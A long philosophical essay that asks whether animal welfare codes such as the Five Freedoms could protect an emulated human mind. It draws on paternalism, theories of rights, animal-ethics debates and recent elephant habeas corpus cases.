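Under all these codes, the keeper decides how the animal lives, within limits set by the government or a certification scheme. The Council addressed its list of duties to "those who have care of livestock". The keeper should take the animal's preferences into account as evidence.

The keeper may trade the animal's interests against human ones. Parliament banned only *unnecessary* pain and distress in 1968, so a court must consider what the pain was for. The Council wanted to improve welfare "within the proper constraints of an efficient livestock industry", and to find a "fair compromise" between the Freedoms and commercial realities. *Brighton v RSPCA NSW*, a 2024 legal article, concludes that animal welfare "invariably subordinates animal wellbeing to human interests". "Invariably" is too strong, because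 pointless cruelty is illegal even when the keeper enjoys it, and in 2012 the European Union banned the barren battery cage although it produced cheap eggs. But the law usually lets a keeper continue if the purpose is respectable and there is no cheaper alternative. Whether people should use animals for these purposes at all is a separate dispute.

The Five Freedoms do not include freedom from being killed, and the Council's list of a keeper's duties ends with "humane slaughter". The same report calls a rise in deaths the ultimate measure of damage to animals. A hen's death in the shed is therefore evidence of poor welfare, but scheduled, painless slaughter is not. The Five Domains share this limitation. *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model* identifies the theory behind them as hedonism, the view that an animal's welfare depends entirely on its feelings. An assessor who accepts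 that theory can grade the fear and pain before a death but not the loss of the years the animal would have lived. Government scientists and others have used the model to compare ways of killing pests and pick out the less harmful ones.

Enforcement depends on people, because an animal can't start a court case and there won't be one if nobody notices the cruelty. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *Animal Welfare* (1986), the government relied on state vets to visit farms and check compliance with the codes, while the Council could only advise. Food companies also employ auditors. Courts usually deal with cruelty after it has happened, and Canadian courts have heard evidence based on the Five Domains about how much an animal suffered.

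Giving animals more choice does not change this. Suppose the owner fits a door that the mare can push open whenever she wants to go into the field. This improves her life, but the owner decided that there would be a door, and he can still bolt it, sell her to someone whose stable has none, or have a vet put her down. Littlewood and colleagues accept that a keeper may restrict an animal's choices for its own good, such as by caging an injured animal so that it rests. Their stated aim is for animals to have the *pleasure* of making choices and a sense of control. If choosing frightened the mare, a keeper who followed that aim would have a reason to offer her fewer choices.

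A legislature could make such doors compulsory. The duty would still fall on the owner, and an inspector would have to enforce it, because the mare could not demand the door or agree to do without it. This arrangement seems reasonable for a horse, because nobody can explain to her why she has to stay in the stable while her leg heals. It is much harder to justify for an emulated person, who could understand the explanation and disagree with it.

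## Applying a welfare code to someone who can consent and refuse

Izak Tait of Auckland University of Technology rewrote the Five Freedoms for conscious AI systems in *Lions and Tigers and AI, Oh My* (2024). He argues that the law protects certain animals because they are sentient, that anything conscious can feel pleasure and pain, and that a conscious AI would therefore deserve the same protection. He later concedes that nobody knows whether a conscious AI would feel either. That uncertainty weakens his argument, but it matters less for an emulated person, whose feelings would come from a copy of a human brain.

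In Tait's version of the Five Freedoms, freedom from hunger becomes freedom from "resource deprivation", meaning a lack of electricity, computing power, data or network access. Freedom from disease becomes freedom from malfunction and "systemic degradation". Freedom from discomfort covers stress on the servers as well as anything unpleasant in a virtual world. Freedom from fear and distress is unchanged, and freedom to express normal behaviour becomes freedom from constraints on "inherent functions".

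Tait applies the list to three imaginary systems: a hospital monitor, a traffic controller and SARA, a self-aware personal assistant. SARA's owner must not abuse it or pressure it into unethical tasks that conflict with its goals. Tait notes that an AI, unlike an animal, could tell people in words what it needs. But he doesn't discuss consent, or what the owner should do if SARA refuses one of the five freedoms or no longer wants to be an assistant. He would replace the framework with one designed for persons if an AI proved to be self-aware, yet he thinks the existing one is adequate for SARA until the law gives such systems rights. An emulated person would be in SARA's position from her first day.

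### The five freedoms, one at a time

#### Hunger and thirst

An emulated person needs electricity to exist. If her emulation includes a simulated body, she will also feel hungry when its blood sugar falls. A host that followed the Farm Animal Welfare Council's wording would give her a steady power supply and keep food in her virtual kitchen.

Suppose the emulated bookkeeper stops eating because the company that hosts her won't let her move to another host. The company can make her feel full by changing one number, without a feeding tube. Under an animal code, it would have strong reason to do so, just as a farmer should call a vet when a cow stops eating.

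Doctors follow the opposite rule with prisoners on hunger strike. Under the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised 2017), forced feeding is never acceptable, even when the doctor means well. A doctor must check that the striker is mentally competent, explain what fasting will do to her and ask every day whether she wants to go on. If she does, and nobody is coercing her, the doctor must respect her decision even though it will predictably harm her. The ban covers artificial feeding against a competent striker's will whether or not anyone holds her down, so it should also cover changing the number.

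Leaving her hungry would be neglect if she wanted to eat. But once she has freely refused food, the company may leave her hungry, and filling her stomach would wrong her. It must still keep food within her reach, and it may not make the rest of her care conditional on her ending the fast.

However, her strike may achieve little. Prisoners who fast pressure the authorities by risking death and attracting bad publicity. If the company has given the bookkeeper a body that can't starve, her fast puts little pressure on the company. She could refuse electricity instead, but a company that wants to save money might willingly suspend her.

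#### Discomfort

Suppose she wants to climb a simulated mountain in winter, with the cold and exhaustion switched on. The Council's code calls for shelter and a comfortable place to rest. Tait counts an experience as negative only if it leaves the being worse off overall, so he could allow the climb if it eventually did her good, as painful surgery can. But she may not expect any benefit. She may just want to know what the real mountain was like for a friend who died there. Her consent should be enough, as long as she can stop whenever she likes. If the company secretly warmed the air by fifteen degrees, it would comply better with the code but deny her the experience she chose.

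The law does not accept consent as a defence to certain forms of assault, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* points out. If an emulation asked another to beat her unconscious, a court might well apply the same rule, even though the host could repair her injuries afterwards.

#### Pain, injury and disease

Errors in the scan have left the bookkeeper with a slight stammer and a quick temper, and the company has written a patch to fix both. The Council's code requires "rapid diagnosis and treatment", and Tait would require an owner to restore whatever has degraded. The bookkeeper refuses the patch because she has had both traits for ten years and doesn't want engineers altering her mind.

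John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that each person is sovereign "over his own body and mind". A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her even if the operation goes well. The company would wrong the bookkeeper in the same way by installing the patch, unless she agreed to it, in which case it would be ordinary treatment.

The decision is harder if the fault also affects her judgement, because the company can then call her refusal a symptom. It might start a repaired copy of her and ask whether the copy is glad of the repair. The copy probably would be, but so would a copy the company had edited to be grateful. The bookkeeper herself hasn't agreed in either case. An independent assessor should find out whether *she* understands the fault, the patch and what will happen without it. People with damaged brains can often understand such things, so the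 fault alone doesn't prove that she can't.

Mill held that a person is sovereign only over what concerns herself. If the fault were a virus that could spread to other emulations on the same servers, the company could act without her agreement, though it should try isolating her before editing her.

#### Fear and distress

The bookkeeper's father dies. The Council's code requires conditions that "avoid mental suffering", and the company could comply by turning down her grief or by never telling her the news. She would rather grieve, because she loved him and would think it a kind of betrayal to feel nothing. Mill included "thought and feeling" in each person's liberty. The company could properly turn the grief down a little if she couldn't sleep for weeks and asked for relief, but without her request the edit would take away something she values.

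Freedom from fear and distress is the most dangerous of the five freedoms for the bookkeeper, because a host can comply with it more completely than any farmer can. According to Tait, fear and distress come from a being's perception that it can't control its surroundings, and increase as that perception gets stronger. A host could reduce the bookkeeper's fear by giving her more control, or by editing her perception and leaving her as powerless as before. An inspector who measured only distress would pass the host in both cases.

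#### Normal behaviour

Under this freedom, the Farm Animal Welfare Council's *Report on the Welfare Implications of Farm Assurance Schemes* (2005) still calls for the "company of the animal's own kind". It is unclear whether the bookkeeper's own kind means humans in general, other emulations or copies of herself. She might also want to give up sleep, do without a body, or live alone for a year. An assessor who used ordinary human life as the standard would have to count each as a failure by the host. Mill thought a person's way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, whether or not it is the best in itself.

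Tait's "inherent functions" would make matters worse for the bookkeeper. In his examples, the traffic controller should be free to manage traffic and the assistant free to assist. A company could claim that her inherent function is bookkeeping and that it respects her freedom by giving her more bookkeeping to do. Webster's "freedom of choice" suits her much better, since the company would have to offer her real alternatives and she could ignore them.

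All five cases depend on the difference between supplying something and making sure it has its intended effect. A farmer is responsible for both. The law should require a host to supply food, shelter, repair and company, and let an emulated person decide how much of them to accept.

### Protecting her from herself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines paternalism by three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because it believes that she will be better off. Much of what a host might describe as care would fail the third condition. For example, a company that removes the bookkeeper's grief because she has been making mistakes in the accounts is protecting its own income.

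Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* begins with Mill's claim that nobody may tell a "human creature of ripe years" not to do as he chooses with his life for his own benefit. Mill allowed society to restrict an adult's liberty only to protect other people. Mill's best-known example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a bystander may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger.

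Joel Feinberg drew a general principle from cases like the bridge. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's conclusion that the state may prevent self-regarding harm only when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when it must intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. Philosophers call this view soft paternalism, because it protects people only from harm they haven't really chosen. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop the man even if he knew the bridge was unsafe and wanted to cross anyway.

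Soft paternalism would let the company pause the simulated mountain to check that the bookkeeper understands how cold it will get. If she collapsed during her hunger strike and there were serious doubts about whether she had fasted freely, a doctor could revive her and ask. The Malta declaration has a similar exception for advance refusals that someone may have made under duress, but if the striker recovers her faculties and still wants to fast, the doctor must let her. Emulations face an additional danger, because a host could suspend her "to find out" and take six months over it while losing almost nothing itself. The law would need to limit such a pause to hours and require the host to ask her as soon as it ends.

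Hard paternalists also have a good argument from Mill himself. He thought the law should not let people sell themselves into slavery, because a person who did so would use her liberty to destroy it. Dworkin extends the idea and, according to Arneson's summary, would accept some restrictions that improve a person's ability to lead a rationally ordered life. The bookkeeper could give up more than any human slave, because she could agree to an edit that stopped her from ever wanting to refuse anything again. The law should forbid a host to make that edit even if she asks for it. This exception protects her later choices, so it wouldn't let the company warm the mountain or cure her grief.

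### Is a right a protected interest or a protected choice?

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what rights do for the people who have them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights describes two main camps. Will theorists, such as Kant and H. L. A. Hart, think a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. On their view, you have a right that others leave your computer alone because you can also let them use it. Interest theorists, such as Jeremy Bentham and Joseph Raz, think a right protects something good for its holder, whether or not she can waive it.

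On the interest theory, a mare may have a right to water, and the Five Freedoms could be a list of rights that animals have but can't enforce. On the will theory, a mare has no rights, because she can't release anyone from a duty. An interest theorist could therefore accept that a welfare code protects the bookkeeper's rights, but a will theorist would ask whether the bookkeeper can waive its terms.

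The will theory explains very well why her refusal binds the company, but it also implies that infants and comatose adults have no rights, because they can't exercise control. A suspended emulation is in much the same condition as someone in a coma, so on this theory she might lose her rights just when deleting her is easiest. The theory also can't account for rights that nobody can waive, such as the right not to be enslaved.

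The interest theory protects her while she is suspended. But it has more trouble explaining why the company must obey her when the company knows better than she does what is good for her. An interest theorist can answer that making her own decisions is one of her interests, but must then explain why that interest should so often outweigh her health.

Gopal Sreenivasan's hybrid theory of rights suits an emulated person better than either the will theory or the interest theory. It gives someone who holds a claim as much control over the other person's duty as serves the holder's interests. An emulated person would control the duties about her food, repair and comfort, since she is usually the best judge of those. She could not waive the ban on enslaving her, because the power to do so would mostly benefit people who wanted to enslave her.

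### What a code would do for her

A legislature could pass a welfare code without deciding whether an emulation is a human being or a legal person. Tait counts this as an advantage of his framework, which "sidesteps" personhood. The advantage could be large for an emulated person, because the argument over whether she is a "human being" under the treaties might take decades, and some American states have laws that would probably deny her personhood in the meantime. Under a welfare code, a duty to keep her free from pain could apply from the day her host first starts her.

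A code also requires hosts to take specific steps. Human rights treaties bind states, and a general ban on cruelty wouldn't specify how much computing power a company must reserve, how often it must save her state or what it must do if it goes bankrupt. A code can set these requirements in terms that an inspector can check.

A welfare code would also cover emulations who can't complain because they are suspended or because their host has edited out their ability to complain. Rights that depend on someone making a claim are of little use to them.

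Tait also argues, much less convincingly, that countries are likely to adopt principles written in clear, simple language, because such principles are easy to understand and so don't conflict with different cultures and legal systems. But a principle that is easy to understand can still conflict with a culture or legal system, and people often reject an idea because they have understood it.

### Why she might find it demeaning

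Even if the bookkeeper is safe, comfortable and free from pain, she could still object that an animal code gives her the legal standing of livestock. Feinberg described a right as something a person can demand "without embarrassment or shame". A host that breaks a duty it owes to her has wronged her and ordinarily owes her an apology and compensation, whereas under an animal code it answers to an inspector. The Farm Animal Welfare Council said in 2005 that the purpose of farm certification is "to serve the buyer's needs". A certificate for emulation hosting on that model would reassure the customers who rent the bookkeeper's time.

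The other complaints concern what such a code allows. The Council's list permits slaughter, and Tait's likewise doesn't include freedom from deletion. He thinks people could ethically own and use a conscious AI as they do animals.

Tait goes further in a later paper, *Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025), which sorts AI systems into five tiers by their consciousness, self-awareness and agency. A system's lowest score on these three measures decides its tier. Conscious systems in the third tier are protected like animals, and their owners may destroy them for a justifiable reason. The fourth tier, which he calls "Slaves", is for self-aware systems that can act independently. Nobody may deactivate or destroy them, but they are still property. Systems that match human adults on all three measures enter the fifth tier as "Second-Class Citizens". They can own property and make contracts, but they can't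 vote and need the government's permission to create offspring.

An emulated person has an adult's abilities and so belongs in the top tier, but she would remain property until assessors were confident of her scores. Tait would keep self-aware beings as property because he expects prejudice and fear of losing control to make the public resist anything more. He chose the word "slave" partly so that its history would create pressure for reform, and he thinks beings in his fourth tier would be far better off than the slaves of the transatlantic trade. But his framework, like the Caribbean codes that guaranteed rations and medical care, sets no date for ownership to end, and he accepts that public resistance might prolong the transition. A politician who wanted to do nothing more for emulations could cite the code as proof that the law already protected them.

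A legislature could avoid some of this by adding a ban on deletion to a welfare code, as Tait does for his fourth tier. A minimum standard also doesn't always become a maximum. In Britain, retailers and farm certification schemes have added their own requirements to the legal minimum as buyers' expectations rose, although the Council complained of a lack of documented evidence that animals on certified farms were any better off. But the bookkeeper would still rely on her customers' sympathy, whereas other adults can vote and sue.

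### Guard rails and prison meals

A welfare standard is not demeaning in itself. Prisons have standards for food and heating, and factories must put guards on dangerous machines, but nobody thinks such rules give machinists the status of animals. A machinist can vote for the legislators who make the rules, sue her employer and resign. A prisoner has lost some of these powers, but he can still go to court about his cell. A welfare code would demean the bookkeeper if it replaced her decisions with someone else's.

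In many places, though, the machinist can't agree to work without the guard, even for double pay. Philosophers would call this impure paternalism, because the law restricts the employer in order to protect workers who might accept the danger. This is easier to justify than force-feeding her, since nobody does anything to her body or mind. A law could similarly forbid companies to host an emulation without keeping a secure backup. The bookkeeper might resent the law for ruling out a cheaper service she would have chosen. But it would be easier to justify than a rule requiring the company to relieve her grief, because it would govern what hosts may sell rather than what she may feel.

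Emulated people should also have a say in writing such rules. Everyone in a democracy is sometimes outvoted on rules they must follow, such as those on workplace safety, but animals have no vote at all on the welfare codes that cover them.

### Choosing inside someone else's computer

The analysis so far depends on the bookkeeper's consent and refusal, and the company can influence both. The World Medical Association holds that decisions made under threats, peer pressure or coercion have no moral force, and it warns doctors that a detainee's instructions may not be voluntary. A prison can frighten or isolate a hunger striker, and a host can do the same to the bookkeeper and also change what she wants.

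Milder influence is hard to avoid. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who recommend "nudging" people towards better decisions, argue that every way of presenting options makes some choices more likely, as when a cafeteria puts the fruit at eye level. They would steer people only towards goals those people already have, and would leave every option open. A host has its own goals, and it controls far more than how options are presented. It decides when to ask the bookkeeper a question, how tired she is and what she has heard that day. If it makes her enjoy routine work a little more on Monday and offers her a longer contract on Tuesday, her signature is mainly evidence that the edit worked.

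Her decisions should still count when there is doubt about whether the host has interfered with her mind. If that doubt allowed the host or a guardian to decide for her, then the more a host interfered, the less anyone would have to listen to her. The Malta declaration deals with the same doubt about hunger strikers by directing doctors to protect them from coercion and then respect what they decide. Modern disability law also prefers helping people decide to deciding for them.

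A court could start by asking who gains from her decision. When the bookkeeper refuses something the company wants, such as the patch, the refusal is probably her own, because she has held out against the company's influence. When she agrees to longer hours, a memory edit or her own deletion, somebody independent should check whether the choice is her own. They should also check any refusal that saves the company money, such as turning down computing time or a free lawyer.

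The declaration shows roughly what a check would involve. A doctor talks to the striker in private, any interpreter must be unconnected to the detaining authority, and the doctor owes loyalty to the patient ahead of the prison that pays him. But the company can monitor anything the bookkeeper says on its own hardware. An adviser would have to run her on a different machine and compare her present state with an earlier record that the company couldn't alter. The comparison might reveal a crude edit, but it would be much less likely to reveal months of skilful persuasion, because ordinary experience also changes a brain.

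After the interview, she would go back to the company's servers with her memory of it, which the company might be able to read. A ban on reading it would help only if someone could detect a breach. She would be safer if she didn't have to go back, so a right to move to another host would do more than any interview to make her consent free. She would still have to find a host she could afford, and that host would have the same power over her mind.

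## Humane use or no use: the animal ethics dispute since 1975

Animal welfare codes rest on the assumption that humans may keep and use animals. Philosophers have disputed this since the 1970s. Welfarists think people may use animals if they treat them humanely, while abolitionists think people must not own or use them at all. A legislature that adapted an animal code for emulations would be taking the welfarists' side, probably without noticing.

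### Singer: equal pain counts equally

The philosopher Peter Singer began the modern debate with *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argues that any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that an interest counts the same whoever has it. A pig's pain therefore matters as much as an equally bad pain in a human, and discounting it because of the pig's species is a prejudice, like racism. Most people in rich countries can eat well without factory-farmed meat, so the pigs suffer only to give people a small pleasure. Singer concludes that people should stop supporting factory farming.

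Singer's argument still permits some use of animals. He is a utilitarian, so he judges actions by their consequences for everyone affected. He would allow a painful experiment on a few animals if it would cure thousands of patients and nothing less harmful would work. He later argued that painlessly killing an animal with no wishes about its future may not be wrong if an equally happy animal takes its place. In his view, killing someone who has plans is worse because it prevents them from carrying out those plans.

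Singer's principle would help the emulated bookkeeper if her host discounted her pain because she is software. It would protect her much less from a host with a good cause. If a drug company's tests on a hundred copies could spare millions of patients from pain, a utilitarian might approve them without asking the copies. The bookkeeper's plans count against deleting her, but her host, unlike a pig farmer, can replace her with a copy that has the same plans. A utilitarian who cared only about whether somebody carried out the plans would see little loss, though the bookkeeper would object that she also plans to go on living herself.

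### Regan: no subject of a life is merely a means

Tom Regan, an American philosopher, argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) against judging the use of animals by adding up its benefits. He called a being a "subject of a life" if it has beliefs, desires, memories and a sense of its own future, and if its life can go well or badly for it regardless of its usefulness to others. He thought normal mammals over a year old certainly qualify. In his view, all subjects of a life have equal inherent value, and nobody may treat them merely as a means to other people's ends. Regan argued that farmers and experimenters treat animals this way and must stop, even if they are kind and the results are useful.

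An emulated person is clearly a subject of a life, so nobody could own her. Regan's principle forbids using her merely as a means, but it allows employment. Customers can use her skills as a bookkeeper, just as they use a plumber's, and still respect her if she freely agreed to the work and can leave it. A pig can't agree to be farmed, so the principle would end pig farming.

Regan accepted that harm to someone is sometimes unavoidable. If a lifeboat can hold only four of its five passengers, and one of them is a dog, he would throw the dog overboard, because death would harm it less than it would harm a human. Suppose a hospital's emergency generator can power either a patient's ventilator or the server that runs the bookkeeper. If her state is safely stored, she would lose a few hours and the patient would lose his life, so the hospital should suspend her. If nobody has saved her state,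 both stand to lose their lives, and having a body does not give the patient priority.

### Francione: what happens when the law weighs property against its owner

Gary Francione, an American law professor, thinks that the main obstacle is the legal status of animals. Animal People's *Animals, Property and the Law* (1996), a review of his 1995 book of that name, reports that he calls the present system "legal welfarism". Francione (1996), in *Animals as Property*, argues roughly as follows:

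1. Western law divides the world into persons, who can have rights, and things, which persons own. Animals are things.
2. Welfare laws forbid "unnecessary" suffering, so a court has to weigh the animal's interests against its owner's.
3. The owner has rights, including the right to use his property. The animal has none.
4. Courts therefore accept the use as legitimate and count as necessary whatever the industry normally does to carry it out.
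5. The animal wins only when the harm serves no accepted purpose.

Francione concludes that the law only appears to weigh animals' interests against their owners'. In his view, laws that only regulate use, such as those requiring larger laboratory cages, strengthen animals' status as property and reassure the public. He would rather ban particular practices, because a ban recognises that animals have some interests that nobody may trade away for any benefit. In another article, Francione (1996) counts Singer among the welfarists, because Singer too would give up any animal interest for a large enough benefit. On his website, Abolitionist Approach, Francione adds that courts could not balance a slave's interests against an owner's either. Judge Ruffin had said much the same in *State v. Mann*, but to justify ruling for a man who had shot an enslaved woman.

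The argument describes most animal law well, but not every case. Francione takes part of his account of "necessary" suffering from Lord Coleridge's judgment in *Ford v. Wiley* (1889), yet the farmer lost that case. The court weighed his profit against the pain of the cattle he owned, and held that sawing off their horns was cruel even though it raised their price.

Welfarists reply that animals alive today can't wait for abolition. A hen moved out of a battery cage is better off this year, whatever the effect on public opinion. They also think one reform can lead to another. Britain banned veal crates in 1990, sow stalls in 1999 and fur farming in 2000, while calves, pigs and mink remained property. Francione saw no evidence in 1996 that welfare laws lead to abolition, and no country has since ended animal farming. But the fur ban shows that a legislature can end a whole use of animals without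 first changing their legal status. Francione could fairly answer that he recommends this kind of prohibition. Having no owner doesn't protect an animal much either, since British law protects a pet rat far better than a wild one.

His distinction between regulation and prohibition is a good test of a draft code for emulations. A clause that guarantees the bookkeeper eight hours' rest regulates her use, and hosts could later ask for an exception in tax season, whereas a clause that forbids any host to delete her for any sum of money gives her an interest nobody can trade away. The welfarists' reply is just as strong, though. If thousands of emulations were already running as property, a campaigner who opposed rest hours because they made ownership look respectable would be asking those emulations to go without rest for the sake of his strategy. He could instead support the rest hours and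 demand that the same statute set a date for ownership to end.

### Cochrane: rights for animals, but no right to be free

The British political theorist Alasdair Cochrane takes a position between the two camps. In *Animal Rights and Animal Experiments* he argues that animals have a right not to be killed or made to suffer in experiments, but no general right against being used. He reasons that liberty has no value in itself for most animals, an argument he sets out in detail in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* (2009).

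Cochrane starts with why liberty matters to people. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has a pleasant life with good friends and a loving wife, but he doesn't know that they are all actors and that his town is a television set. Most viewers still think he is badly off. Cochrane adds a woman brought up as a slave who wants only to serve her master, and does. Truman's life is pleasant and the woman's desires are satisfied, so something else must explain what is wrong with their lives. Cochrane argues that neither can "frame, revise and pursue" a conception of a good life. Most adults have this capacity, so taking away their freedom harms them even if they never feel worse.

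Cochrane argues that most animals have desires but can't reflect on and judge them. A well-kept dog can pursue food, company and exercise inside its owner's house, so captivity deprives it of nothing it could have used. Raising a child solely to be a gymnast would wrong her even if she enjoyed it, but training a horse to jump wrongs the horse only if it suffers. Cochrane concludes that people may keep and use most animals and that the law should regulate how. He makes an exception for great apes, whales and dolphins, which may be able to reflect on their desires, and would ban keeping and using them as a precaution. He also accepts that confinement often makes other animals suffer, and names elephants among the species that need a lot of space.

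Some philosophers think his standard is too demanding. *Liberty and valuing sentient life* argues that ordinary concern about animal pain already commits people to valuing animals' liberty for its own sake. Others hold that living at somebody else's mercy is bad for any creature that acts on its own wishes, including a dog with a kind owner.

The bookkeeper has a right to liberty even if Cochrane's argument about animals is correct. He doesn't discuss emulations, but he denies animals this right because they do not form and revise plans for their lives. The bookkeeper can decide that accountancy is a waste of her life and train as a translator. By Cochrane's argument, a host that keeps her at the accounts harms her even if she is comfortable and her work is easy. He says that giving slave owners a "duty of care" could not have cured slavery, and the same must hold for the owner of an emulated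 person. Truman's town resembles a virtual flat in which the host controls the weather, the neighbours and the news, and the contented slave could be an emulation whose host has edited her to enjoy her work.

Cochrane also thinks that people with this capacity have an interest in freedom from domination, meaning that no one has the power to interfere with them at will. A kind master who never interferes with his slave still dominates him, because he could interfere at any time. Every host has that power over the emulations on its hardware. So the bookkeeper is not free even if her host is considerate, which is a further reason to give her a right to move.

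Cochrane's view ties the value of liberty to an ability that a host could remove, a weakness that matters more for emulations than for people. If the host edited away the bookkeeper's ability to question her own desires, she would become more like the horse, and on this theory keeping her would no longer in itself harm her. So a ban on such edits would also have to stop the host from benefiting after making one.

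### Donaldson and Kymlicka: dependence as a reason for membership

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, two Canadian writers on political philosophy, accept that all sentient animals have basic rights, including a right not to be killed or owned, and ask what else people owe to particular animals because of their history together. They would treat wild animals as separate nations that govern their own territory. Pigeons and urban foxes, which live among people but avoid them, would be "denizens" with a secure right to stay. Domesticated animals would be citizens, because humans brought them into human society and bred them to depend on it. A sheep, for example, would have a right to live in that society and to have officials count her interests as part of the public good. People could still use some of her wool, as long as this didn't make her life worse.

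*Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination* describes one objection to this idea, that animals lack the autonomy citizenship requires. Donaldson and Kymlicka think that people who know an animal well can learn what it wants and speak for it. Whether or not this works for sheep, the bookkeeper doesn't need anyone to speak for her, because she can read a manifesto and stand for office.

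Donaldson and Kymlicka's reason for including domesticated animals applies well to her. People made her and made her dependent on their electricity and hardware. A host will usually cite that dependence to justify being in charge. On their view, it is a reason to give her a place in the society that created her, including a say in the rules for hosts. A nervous legislature might prefer to make her a denizen, with a right to remain but no vote. But she remembers voting, and Donaldson and Kymlicka devised that status for animals that don't want closer ties with people.

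### Elephants before the judges

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has spent more than a decade asking courts to free captive animals through habeas corpus, a procedure in which a judge makes a jailer justify a detention. Its best-known client was Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived in the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant. The group wanted the court to send her to a sanctuary, but didn't claim that the zoo had broken any welfare law.

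New York's highest court ruled against Happy by five votes to two (King, 2022, *Happy the elephant loses legal bid for human rights*). In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore (2022) held that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", so Happy's intelligence and autonomy made no difference. She added that legal persons can usually bear duties as well as rights, and that elephants can't bear duties. New York courts also generally grant the writ only to someone entitled to immediate release, and Happy would have moved from one enclosure to another. DiFiore thought a ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership, and that any such change was for the legislature to make.

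Judge Rowan Wilson dissented. He thought the court should ask whether Happy's confinement was unjust, not whether she was a "person". He also thought the zoo's ownership of her didn't matter, because judges had used the writ to challenge the detention of enslaved people when the law still called them chattels. He would have weighed the value of liberty to Happy against the value of her captivity to the zoo and the public. DiFiore called the comparison with slaves "odious" and objected that Wilson's test would leave judges to decide where an animal would be better off. Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, called Happy's captivity "an affront to a civilized society", according to E&E News.

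Wilson was right about the history, which also shows that Francione's property argument is too sweeping. In 1772 Lord Mansfield used habeas corpus to free James Somerset, whose owner had put him in chains on a ship bound for Jamaica. But DiFiore's point about release has some force, because Somerset went free, while Happy the elephant would only have been moved to another enclosure.

In January 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court voted 6–0 to reject a similar petition for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Elephants Aren’t People and Can’t Sue to Leave a Zoo*. Justice Maria Berkenkotter wrote that the elephants had no standing because an elephant is not a person, Missoula Current reported. The court added, in a passage ArcaMax quotes, that even if the elephants were persons, nobody had shown that the zoo held them unlawfully, because the law lets zoos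 display animals "in exactly the manner the Zoo is doing". The Nonhuman Rights Project asked the court to reconsider, arguing that judges had created this writ and should not have left its limits to the legislature.

The lawfulness point should worry anyone who wants a welfare code for emulations as a first step. Rules that lawmakers passed partly for the animals' benefit helped the zoo show that it was holding Happy legally. DiFiore had likewise objected that personhood for Happy would displace the existing welfare statutes. A host that complied with an emulation code could use the same defence when the bookkeeper asked a court to release her. The legislature could prevent this with a clause stating that compliance does not make a detention lawful.

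The group has kept losing in court. In July 2026 Michigan's Supreme Court refused to hear the group's appeal for chimpanzees in a zoo (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*), though Justice Elizabeth Welch would have heard it (Coleman, 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*). In October a Pennsylvania appeal court dismissed a petition for five elephants from the Pittsburgh Zoo. Judge Kunselman wrote that "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ" (Kunselman, 2026, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*), which fits Francione's account of how courts think. But the trial judge's opinion that she adopted depends on the meaning of "person" and contains little about ownership.

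#### What the bookkeeper could expect

If the bookkeeper petitioned for habeas corpus in a court that followed DiFiore, she would lose unless the court agreed that she was human, even though she could show that she can bear duties by keeping a contract and obeying the law. Setting up a company to own her server wouldn't help. As DiFiore points out, companies can't use habeas corpus because nobody can hold a company in custody.

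Release would also pose the same problem for her as for Happy. A court that took her from one host would have to send her to another, unless she had her own hardware. But unlike Happy, she can say where she wants to go, so a court that cared about her liberty could treat a move to a host of her choice as release.

It would have to act quickly, because a host could move the bookkeeper even faster than a zoo can move elephants. When campaigners learned that the Los Angeles Zoo planned to send its last two elephants to Tulsa, they rushed to file a petition, but the zoo announced the next morning that the elephants had already arrived (*Why captive elephants deserve their day in court*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

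In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Hawaiʻi heard arguments about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants in the Honolulu Zoo. Justice Sabrina McKenna worried about a "slippery slope" of petitions for other species, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*. Justice Todd Eddins brought up the Great Gazoo, an intelligent alien from the cartoon *The Flintstones*, and asked whether such a being could seek habeas corpus if humans held him captive. (Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă* relays this from the New York Times.)

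Gazoo is a far better precedent for the bookkeeper than any elephant. A judge who would free him has accepted that someone outside the human species can have a right to liberty. The judge could then apply Cochrane's test, which asks whether the prisoner can form and revise a plan for his life. Gazoo and the bookkeeper would pass and the elephants probably would not, so McKenna would face few claimants. DiFiore objected to intelligence tests partly because no court may apply one to humans, but this test would only extend the writ to others, without taking it from any human.

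### Would abolition mean that nobody may make an emulation?

Many animal abolitionists think people should care for the domesticated animals already alive but breed no more, because a cow or a pug depends on humans for everything and can never live as anyone's equal. The people who abolished human slavery, by contrast, expected the freed slaves to go on having families. If abolitionism applies to emulations, it could forbid people either to own them or to make them.

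The case for a ban on making emulations is that an emulation is even more dependent on others than a pug is, and no one can ask her beforehand whether she wants to exist. An abolitionist who thinks it wrong to create a being in that position would object to every emulation, even one with a generous host and full legal rights.

The abolitionist argument against breeding domesticated animals goes too far if it also rules out creating emulated people. An emulated person cannot consent to being created, but neither can a child. A dog will always be dependent because it will never understand a lease or earn a living, whereas an emulated person could own her server, hire an engineer and sue him if he did a bad job. Breeders make cows in order to use them, but someone who is dying might have her own brain scanned because she would like to carry on. If the copy is free and secure, it is hard to see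 whom a ban on creating her would protect.

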